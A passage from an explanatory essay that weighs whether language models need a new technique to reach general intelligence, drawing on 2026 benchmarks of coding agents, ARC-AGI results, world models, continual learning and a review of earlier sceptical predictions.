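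Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, a model should succeed at a two-hour task as often as it succeeds in both of two attempts at a one-hour task. Zhao made this comparison in METR's public data and found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the hazard seemed to rise for five leading models, but the same pattern would appear if tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The analysis relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and in the newer release the result varied with how METR had obtained the human times.

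Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can greatly change the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled these differences directly and estimated that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was around 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR staff replied that their own method, which by then gave 42 minutes, should already come close to the figure for random tasks.

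So a short 80% horizon is poor evidence that errors accumulate. If agents mostly fail at particular kinds of work, preventing errors from accumulating over long tasks would not fix those failures. Developers can look for the kinds of task that agents fail at and train on them, as they already do.

### Whether long tasks fail for other reasons

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make ordinary errors, so it would fail them more often even if length added no difficulty of its own. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, therefore propose comparing an agent's success rate on a whole task with the rate predicted from its success on each stage. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should make all four about 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, errors on the separate repairs don't fully explain the failures. They define the horizon residual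 as the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate, here ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A residual near zero means that the failure rates on the separate stages are enough to explain the failure rate on the whole task.

The position paper also cites evidence that agents do worse when they build on their own earlier work. On the ChainSWE benchmark, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own previous changes. Of the 663 later failures in the second condition, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code.

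In the most detailed study of this problem, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (November 2026) turned stretches of the history of 140 real Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation, worked on the code left after the previous request, and never learned whether it had passed the hidden tests.

The ten models in the test completed 95% of requests on average when they attempted them one at a time. When they worked through chains of 20 requests, only 51% of chains ended with code that passed every test. In 39% of chains, the agent had also completed each request when it first came up and had never broken an earlier test.

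If failures were independent, 95% success on each request would give 0.95^20, or 36%, for a chain of 20. This is close to the 39% of chains completed without a mistake, so the horizon residual is near zero. The comparison is rough, because chains differ in difficulty and averages do not multiply neatly. Agents also failed about twice as often on requests that followed an undetected mistake. Both findings can be true because the first mistake disqualifies a chain. The 39% therefore depends on how often first mistakes occur, which is at about the ordinary rate, and not on the damage they do to later work.

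Badly written code was not the main cause. When the earlier code had passed all its tests, agents did about as well building on their own code as on human code, with an average difference of one percentage point. This is reassuring after SlopCodeBench's finding that agents' code deteriorates over repeated extensions, although 20 requests cover only a short part of a software project's life.

Newer models also did much better. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, completed 27.5% of chains without a mistake, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, completed 55.8%. The p^20 formula implies that the failure rate per request fell from about 6% to 3% in those four months. Such a large improvement casts doubt on the claim that the problem requires a new kind of technique.

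### Catching and repairing mistakes

The p^n formula assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that it makes an error at 1% of steps, but something catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. For small error rates, a check that detects a share d of errors, followed by repairs that fix a share r of those, lengthens the horizon by a factor of about

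1 / (1 − d × r).

The repair rate matters as much as the detection rate. After each failure, Cuadron and Gupta told agents that verification had failed, but not why, and gave them one chance to fix the problem. This amounts to perfect detection. Depending on the model, agents repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8% to 30% when they weren't told. In the formula, repair rates of 28% to 60% would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5, far short of ten.

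Under the benchmark's full rules, the message raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, its next request was no more likely to fail than usual. But some repairs broke working tests, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

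Agents were much worse at finding the mistakes on their own. They tended to declare a request finished when their own tests passed, but those tests hardly reduced the chance of a mistake. An agent that has misunderstood a request will probably test for the wrong behaviour too.

A second agent can't be relied on to catch faulty code. In the same study, models that reviewed finished code judged it correctly only 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers, which included all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. Even if an agent repaired everything these reviewers rejected, its horizon would grow by a factor of 1.3 at most. The OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

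Another weakness of using many agents is that they tend to fail on the same things. All ten models completed 16% of the chains on their first attempt, and all ten failed on another 16%. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they missed the same errors.

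Making several attempts helps more when there is a reliable way to choose between them. On average, a single attempt completed the chain 51% of the time, while at least one of eight attempts completed it 71% of the time. A perfect check could gain all 20 percentage points by selecting a successful attempt, but a reviewer that is right 53% of the time would gain little.

The checks on the Bun rewrite were good enough. Up to 64 Claude agents worked on it in parallel and reviewed one another's changes, but they also had the Rust compiler and an existing test suite with about a million assertions. Those tests did not depend on the programming language, so the agents could run them on the new program too.

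### Learning a codebase

Even an agent that never made a careless mistake would start each job unfamiliar with the project, as METR's human testers do. An employee who has spent a year on a project knows which module breaks whenever anyone changes it, and why the team rejected the obvious design. A language model would learn nothing lasting from a year of the same work unless its developer trained it again.

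The usual remedy is to write things down. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes an agent that starts every session with about 250,000 characters of instructions, including hundreds of rules, most of which the developer added after seeing the agent fail. An agent can also search the code and its history each time, and it reads much faster than a person.

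In BOBA, the agents did well whenever the earlier code was correct, even though they remembered nothing from one request to the next. This is less encouraging than it first looks, because each request came with about 600 words of specification on average, and the agents seldom needed to know anything else. The benchmark therefore hardly tests the unwritten knowledge that a long-serving employee would add.

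Notes work for lessons that somebody has put into words, but less well for judgment that comes from experience. A growing set of rules also takes more computation to process and becomes harder to keep consistent. Notes therefore only partly answer this argument. Continual learning would be a more direct solution, and it might well count as a new kind of technique. It is unclear how heavily programming depends on it, though, since software companies already rely on contractors and new employees who know little about the project.

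### What the user meant

A program can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests leave something out. *Let's talk about LLMs* explains Brooks's view that the inherent difficulty of software lies more in specifying, designing and testing a program than in writing it. Brooks also recommended setting aside five-sixths of a software project's time for work other than coding. If he is right, most of the work would remain even if an agent could write perfect code instantly.

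*Let's talk about LLMs* gives a recent example. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular website framework, and had other agents review the changes. The first public version could not run the basic default application and apparently had many security problems. The agents had brought over the original tests one feature at a time, which covered normal use well but left out tests for what should happen when something goes wrong. They therefore had no tests for some of the program's most important behaviour, such as a security component failing safely when part of it is missing.

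Formal verification is a stronger check than testing because a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones tried. Someone states a required property in precise logical language, and a small, trusted program checks each step of a proof that the code has that property. An unreliable language model can write the proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a gap in it. This process catches almost every error that violates the stated property, provided that the compiler and hardware work correctly and the proof's other assumptions hold.

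A proof misses any mistake that the specification doesn't rule out. If a sorting program is only required to put its output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Somebody has to add that the output must contain the same items as the input, and for a website or a payroll system the full list of such requirements is very long. In the BOBA study, the most common mistake for nine of the ten models was breaking something that the request did not mention. A proof would catch this only if somebody had already specified how the rest of the program should behave. Marcus welcomes formal verification as a triumph for symbolic AI, but expects that it may reach its limits on less formal problems.

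No training method can give a model information that exists only in the user's head. Human programmers lack that information too, and good ones get it by asking questions and showing early versions, which agents can also do. An experienced colleague would ask fewer questions because they know the users and the business, so this part of the case depends largely on the previous one, about learning a codebase. The rest is Brooks's inherent difficulty, which a new AI technique would not remove.

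### Unfamiliar designs

Marcus says in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that language models have persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. This suggests they should program well when a design resembles their training data and badly when it is new. METR's comparison between domains gives some support to the general point. Time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly.

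Abenhaïm's case is a good test of the claim about programming. The program has 717,725 lines of code that its developer never published, so the agent could not have memorised it. Much of the code relied on a panel staying open while an AI request was running. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel, reopen it and find the same live output, with nothing lost or repeated. No existing test covered this behaviour, and Abenhaïm thought the change practically impossible without a rewrite.

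The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, first wrote a specification. In 14 further sessions it compared the specification with the code and made about 85 corrections. It then changed 189 files, and in another 17 sessions it compared the code with the specification and fixed 116 more defects. It found none in the last two sessions. The work took three days and cost $2,430, and no person reviewed the code.

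Abenhaïm saw no bugs in the first session or in roughly thirty later ones. That is a good result, but a program that failed in 10% of sessions would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 without a failure. The agent found ten defects in one late session and none in the next, so two clean sessions are not strong evidence that it had found everything. The developer also chose the task, built the agent and judged the outcome. The case shows that a current agent can sometimes make a deep change to unfamiliar code, but one success doesn't show how often agents can do this.

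It also seems to conflict with the BOBA finding that agents are poor reviewers. This may be partly because Abenhaïm's agent had a detailed 55-page specification to compare the code with, and many chances to find each defect. However, nobody ran hidden tests on the result, so the number of defects the sessions missed is unknown.

The BOBA study provides a little statistical evidence on whether familiarity with a project helps. Three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word, but they did not complete measurably more chains from the projects they had memorised. The uncertainty was 12 to 18 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect is still possible. Even Abenhaïm's program, though unusual in its arrangement, used a common language and common components. Agents might do much worse with a programming language or a type of system that hardly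 appears in their training data.

### Are the tools the missing ingredient?

Compilers, tests and proof checkers are symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules and give the same answer every time. Marcus says that Anthropic took the direction the field needed by combining such programs with a neural network in Claude Code, and that this combination, not scaling, made the product better. Marcus more cautiously attributes much of the recent progress on METR's graph to code interpreters, verification and the software around the models.

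Part of this is clearly right, since the largest successes, such as the Bun rewrite, depended on checks that no language model performed. Symbolic software also helped to train the models, because reinforcement learning on programming tasks uses tests to decide the rewards.

The claim about scaling is harder to defend. Cuadron and Gupta ran most of their experiments with one harness (the software that runs a model in a loop), then tried four of the models in three others, including OpenAI's Codex. The models never completed more chains in the other harnesses, and often completed fewer. But switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 in the same harness halved the failure rate per request. In this experiment, the improvement came from better models rather than more elaborate software. Every harness let the agents run code and tests, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do without symbolic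 tools, though they would surely do worse. It also doesn't show whether the better models came from more computation, better data or better training tasks.

Whether the tools count as a breakthrough depends partly on the definition. A language model with a compiler and a test suite can do things that a larger model without them could not practically do, so the combination arguably qualifies. But human programmers have used compilers and tests for decades, and connecting them to a model took ordinary engineering. If this combination was what AI lacked, it already exists, and the need for it is no reason to expect a long wait. The rest of Marcus's programme would be a new technique, but the evidence on programming does not yet show that agents need it.

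Agents' clearest remaining weakness is that they cannot tell when their own work is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta ask developers to make this ability as important a goal as writing the code. Developers could use existing methods to train it, by having a model predict whether its code will pass hidden tests and rewarding it for being right. Such training might only teach models to recognise the mistakes that their developers thought to test for. If models still reviewed code at close to chance after a serious effort, the case for a new technique would be much stronger.

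## What might language models lack for general intelligence, and what is proposed instead?

Even if language models become reliable programmers, they could still lack something general intelligence requires. At Davos in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held that their models would soon rival human intelligence. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a very different view (Fortune, 2026).

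The critics disagree about what is missing, though, and some of the gaps they pointed to narrowed a great deal during 2026.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough for human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the agent takes a particular action, much as someone holding a full cup knows roughly what will happen if they tilt it. An agent with a good world model can compare several plans before trying any of them.

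Learning a world model from video is harder than learning to predict text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network that predicts every pixel also has to predict details, such as the fluttering of leaves, that are unpredictable and rarely matter.

LeCun's design, JEPA, predicts a summary of the missing part instead. A network called an encoder, E, turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers. Another encoder, E′, does the same for a hidden part, y. A predictor, P, then tries to work out the hidden part's numbers from the visible part's, and training reduces the difference between the two:

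loss = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |.

Because the loss compares summaries, the encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But if both encoders left out everything and gave the same numbers for every video, the loss would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. The video version, V-JEPA, avoids this by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E instead of training it directly.

Meta trained the largest published version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. It identified the right motion in 77.3% of clips on one standard test, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Meta then trained it on less than 62 hours of unlabelled recordings of a robot arm to predict the effects of the arm's movements.

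To move an object, the system encodes a picture of the goal and predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements. It chooses the sequence that should end closest to the goal, makes the first movement, then observes the scene again and replans. The method worked on robot arms in new surroundings, without rewards or task-specific training. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere.

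These tasks were short, and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes planning with "given subgoals", meaning that people had already divided the job into stages. LeCun wants a world model largely to do this dividing itself. Transformer gives the example of an office worker who breaks the aim of launching a product in a new market into smaller and smaller steps. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models that could handle this more abstract kind of cause and effect, but V-JEPA 2 is not evidence that they can.

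Meanwhile, language models have become much better at controlling robots. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It did better than most systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic also showed it using physical robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and said that its skills extended to tasks on which it had never explicitly trained. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic predicting that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". (The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods which use more computation usually beat methods that build in human insight.)

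Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 has also operated outside the laboratory, sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

None of these results compares JEPA with a language model on the same task, so JEPA might still learn physical skills from less data. But it is now hard to argue that a model trained mainly on text cannot learn enough about the physical world to act in it. The two approaches may also merge, with JEPA becoming a useful visual component of language models rather than a replacement for them. The V-JEPA 2 researchers connected their encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos.

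### Sutton's learning from experience

Sutton, who developed much of the theory of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, objects that a language model learns what people tend to say in a situation rather than what will happen if it acts. People often cite his bitter lesson in defence of scaling language models, but according to R&D World, he has publicly praised Gary Marcus for arguing early that such models are limited.

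According to a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), acting might matter because it lets a system test what causes what. A system that only reads text or watches video typically learns just which things go together. The report adds that a system does not strictly need a body to run such tests.

Sutton and Barto's best-known method, temporal difference learning, improves an agent's predictions after every step. Let V(s) be the total reward that the agent expects from situation s. After it acts, receives reward r and reaches situation s′, it changes its estimate to

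V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α sets how fast it learns and γ is how much it values later rewards. Suppose that a chess program gives its position a value of 0.5, makes a move and finds itself in a position worth 0.8. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.53, although nobody has won yet. In the common method for training coding agents, by contrast, the agent finishes the whole attempt before the tests produce a reward, and every step in the attempt gets the same credit or blame.

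Learning from experience has had its clearest successes in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without copying human games. StarCraft II, which has far more possible moves, was harder. DeepMind's AlphaStar first had to imitate 971,000 human games, and its training then took the equivalent of 60,000 years of play.

One reply to Sutton, suggested by AlphaStar's history, is that an agent starting with no knowledge may never find a good strategy by chance, and imitation gets it to the point where trial and error can work. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the same point about language models, telling an interviewer that better pre-training speeds up reinforcement learning because the model makes fewer mistakes along the way. Developers have also already adopted much of Sutton's remedy, since reinforcement learning took up more of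 Beam's GPU time than text prediction did.

Sutton wants an agent to keep learning from whatever happens to it, but language models still practise on tasks that their developers chose and then stop learning. This part of the objection, about continual learning, is stronger than the claim that imitation is a bad place to start.

### Chollet's test of new skills

François Chollet's objection to language models is the easiest to test, because he has built tests for it. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and by that definition a model that has practised a million tasks may be very useful without being very intelligent. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his older remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models.

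The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few patterns of coloured squares before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new pattern. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

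The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring works. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so it is a demanding standard. A model that needs ten times as many actions scores 1%. One that finishes every level with 19% more actions than the human scores about 70%.

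When the test came out, no leading model scored even 1%. Scores then rose very fast:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard test | With the provider's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
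| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports the results of the year's competition. The best entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% a year earlier. According to its makers' announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (FinanzNachrichten), the entry used openly available AI and had no internet access.

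Whether a language model has passed ARC-AGI-3 depends on which set of scores is used, and Chollet's own rule favours the higher ones. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and costs are clear. The standard test is still better for comparing companies.

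GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, even though efficiency was supposed to be the hard part. Chollet can reply that the score only counts actions inside the game and ignores the trillions of tokens and the many practice tasks that came before. If efficiency included all the experience that went into a skill, a language model would look very inefficient, but so would almost everything else in deep learning.

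Chollet's proposed remedy is program synthesis, in which a system represents what it has learned as a short program, found by searching for one that reproduces all the examples. The number of possible programs is enormous, so the system uses a neural network to pick which ones to try. A program with the right rule works exactly on new cases, whereas a network that has only learned to approximate the rule may not.

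GPT-6 Astra seems to have learned something like this by itself. ARC Prize found that the model described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. This supports Chollet's view that compact rules help with unfamiliar problems, but counts against the view that a language model needs a separate system to find them.

By the end of 2025, Chollet's organisation had already conceded that AI had changed. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning models alongside the invention of language models in importance, but maintained that AGI still needed new ideas. On that reading, the breakthrough needed for the earlier tests came in 2024, and Chollet was right about the language models that came before it.

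ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent ideas rather than apply known ones. The organisers accept that models can work through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize always intended to keep replacing its tests, so a new one isn't an admission of defeat. Still, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months, so the gap it measured was probably not a fundamental limit.

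### Neurosymbolic systems

Marcus also objects to the idea that a single method could produce general intelligence. Marcus argues that the mind has different parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. Marcus's favourite AI system is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It is a strong argument for specialised systems but little help in working out how to build a general one. Marcus suggests that AGI may not be the right goal for now.

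A more direct test is to see how well symbolic methods work without any neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which searches for short programs that explain an ARC puzzle's examples. It ranks these programs by how much they compress the examples. Suppose one program takes 100 bits to write down and another 50 to correct its errors, while a second program takes 60 bits and needs 120 for corrections. The first ranks higher because its total is 150 bits, against 180 for the second. AlexNot keeps the best candidates, varies them at random and repeats the process.

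AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24% for the winner alone. The improvement suggests that the two kinds of system solve somewhat different puzzles, though part of it might come from combining any two systems.

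The result would have been more striking a year earlier. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, although at far greater expense. A neural network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so a small network without a symbolic component could do about as well as the combination.

OpenAI is betting against Marcus on this. Brockman expects one model to handle speech, images and text, and says that maintaining two separate lines of models is very hard when computation is scarce. Language models already get many of the benefits of symbolic methods by running ordinary programs, as coding agents do with compilers and tests. There is much less evidence for Marcus's stronger claim that AI needs explicit knowledge and rules built into its design.

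### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever thinks that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students who enter programming contests. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are more like the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find.

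This would explain why a model can score well on tests but disappoint at work. It also fits some of the evidence on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and it scored nearly four times the previous record. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

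Witness is one person's benchmark, and Anthropic has not explained where the gain came from. Newer models have also overtaken Opus 5. But the comparison is a good test of Sutskever's claim, because a model that generalised better should improve by similar amounts on public and private puzzles.

Driving is another common example. A learner in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of Waymo's distance was ordinary service rather than practice the system needed, and a teenager has already spent many years watching things move.

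Waymo's system isn't a language model, so if it generalises badly from limited experience, the problem probably lies with deep learning as a whole, and switching to JEPA might not fix it. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot-arm data, but it had already been trained on more than 114 years of video.

If poor generalisation only means that models need more practice than people, developers can supply that practice for any kind of work valuable enough to justify the cost, roughly as they have done for programming. But if models fail whenever the work differs from what they practised, no collection of training tasks will be complete, and AGI in the strict sense, which includes learning new work, would need something else. Fable 5.2's results with robots favour the first possibility, and Ning's favour the second.

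Sutskever has said less than the other critics about a remedy. "Generalise better" describes a goal, and many different techniques might achieve it.

### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Training it further on each day's work is risky, because the same parameters store many skills, and changing them to fit new material can damage existing skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model that changed every day would also be hard to test for safety, and a company with millions of customers would have to store what each one had taught the model without mixing up their private information.

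Most of the progress in 2026 came from giving models better memory without changing their parameters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two such changes. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning instead of discarding it after every action. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

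GPT-6 Astra's scores depended heavily on what it could remember. On the standard test, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write, it scored 38.6% with a medium amount of reasoning and 62.7% with the maximum. When it could also keep its reasoning, it scored at least 98.4% at both settings. Longer reasoning therefore partly made up for poor memory, but added little once the model could keep its reasoning.

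In another approach, Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code. Their work won first prize for a paper in the 2026 ARC competition.

These methods all help a model within a single game, but that doesn't show it would play its hundredth game better than its first, which is closer to what continual learning means. Some ARC competitors do change a model's parameters by training it briefly on a puzzle's own examples before it answers, but they usually discard the changes before the next puzzle.

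Those who think language models are sufficient expect memory outside the model to supply what is missing. The amount of information is manageable. An employee who reads, writes and hears 20,000 words on each of 250 working days gets through 5 million words a year, which would fit easily on a phone and which an agent could search in seconds. As with notes on a codebase, it is harder to record judgment that nobody has put into words. An agent could review its records every night and write down general lessons, but the lessons might be wrong, and somebody would have to catch the mistakes.

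Continual learning is the clearest of the missing abilities. GPT-5 cannot store new long-term memories, and no score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that later models can. Nobody has established how much intellectual work depends on this ability when a model can search a record of everything it has done and its developer releases a better version every few months.

### What researchers thought in 2025

The critics often cite a survey in the AAAI's report on the future of AI research, in which 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, 53% of them from North America. About 67% worked in universities and 19% in corporate research, and around a fifth were students.

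That is a broad group, but the 76% may come from a much smaller one, because participants chose which subjects to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, for example, and the AAAI warns that their answers may be biased for this reason. If about the same share answered the question about AGI, the 76% would be roughly 110 out of 150 people. The random error would be about seven percentage points either way, but a much bigger concern is that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

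The question's wording also makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. "Current AI approaches" includes more than language models, so a negative answer applies to more than language models. But "scaling up" excludes any new technique, however small, so someone who expected AGI within three years from language models with better memory and a new training stage could reasonably have answered "very unlikely". Respondents were not asked about dates either.

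The survey's biggest weakness is its age. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and the best 50% time horizon was about an hour. Respondents had not seen a language model control a robot well, master unfamiliar games or help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The survey is good evidence that most academic researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but it can't show what they would say now. Asking the same people the same question again would be far more useful than continuing to cite the old results.

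### How much the disagreement matters

If each critic claimed to have found the only missing piece, at most one of them could be right. The probabilities of four such claims could average at most 25%, and someone with no reason to favour one claim should put each below 25%, because the missing piece may be one that nobody has named. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that depends on a particular remedy, such as JEPA or program synthesis.

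The proposals overlap. LeCun wants reinforcement learning as well as a world model, and Sutton wants agents that learn continually. In the AAAI survey, more than 60% saw a need for symbolic methods, and 75% of those who answered about physical AI thought embodiment was important for future research. Several of these proposals could be partly right, so a partial success for one wouldn't refute the others.

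The critics' disagreement casts much less doubt on their shared claim that something is missing than on their individual accounts of what it is. The shared claim is true if even one critic has identified a real gap, whether or not any of the proposed remedies would work. But their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be, because they are mostly interpreting the same visible failures. When language models stop failing in those ways, all the critics lose some of their evidence together.

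That largely happened in 2026. Controlling robots and succeeding at unfamiliar games no longer clearly separate language models from what the critics wanted. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, if AGI means matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people. The definition also leaves out most of what a job involves, including dealing with other people.

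The best remaining case for a missing technique is therefore narrower than the critics' original one. It is that models may need a new technique to learn lastingly from experience and to generalise to truly unfamiliar work. Neither ability obviously requires abandoning the transformer. A method for updating a model safely after release could be just a new training stage, which would change current systems much less than LeCun's or Marcus's programme. The critics agree that something is missing, but their disagreement makes it very uncertain how large an advance is needed.

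## How have past predictions that language models would stall turned out?

Sceptics have predicted since at least 2022 that language models would soon stop improving much, and some of these predictions are now old enough to check. The results bear on step 2 of the argument, the claim that more of the same will not be enough. Here, a prediction has failed if events contradict it, has held if events match it, and is undecided if its date is still ahead or its wording would fit either outcome.

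### Ruthenis's predictions of March 2025

Thane Ruthenis's essay *A Bear Case* is unusually easy to check because it makes many specific claims. The main claim is that no known way of improving AI will lead to AGI. Reasoning models were already available when Ruthenis wrote it, so the claim covers reinforcement learning as well as text prediction.

| Ruthenis's prediction | December 2026 |
|---|---|
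| Larger models, up to GPT-6, will bring only subtle improvements | Failed for the models with those names, undecided for size alone |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond easily checked work | Undecided |
| Models will reliably fail outside the tasks they trained on | Failed |
| AI will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Failed (too optimistic) |
| Longer reasoning will not lead to mathematics being "solved" | Failed on most readings |
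| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Failed |
| Software agents will keep breaking down on complex codebases | Failed as a general rule |
| Language models will raise productivity mostly as tools | Held so far |
| The current approach will not produce AGI or autonomous "10x engineers" by the 2030s | Undecided |
| Someone will find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s | Undecided |

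The prediction about larger models is hard to judge because Ruthenis used "GPT-6" to mean a model with about 10,000 times GPT-4's computation, and no company has announced one that large. Ruthenis had also noticed that OpenAI seemed to be planning to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products. The GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI launched in September 2026 was much more than a subtle improvement, but a large part of the gain may have come from reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

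The evidence is mixed for work that is hard to check. Models designed AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, which fits Ruthenis's view. But Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games. Those results refute the claim that models "reliably" fail outside their training tasks, though not the weaker claim that they often do.

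Ruthenis thought that language models were no better at staying on course through a long task than in the days of GPT-3.5. Since then, 50% time horizons have reached 27 hours, and agents have rewritten a program of half a million lines. An engineer supervised that rewrite, so it is still consistent with the prediction that language models would mostly be tools.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's best model solved about 40% of the main set in December 2025, so Ruthenis was too optimistic about the benchmark. Within a year, however, Ruthenis's forecast for mathematics itself proved far too pessimistic.

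Ruthenis did allow for being wrong about mathematics, and wrote that if AI solved it, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions.

### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis thought a language model could solve only problems whose solutions are in its training data, and problems very similar to those. Famous open problems are a good test of this view, because nobody has written down their solutions. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

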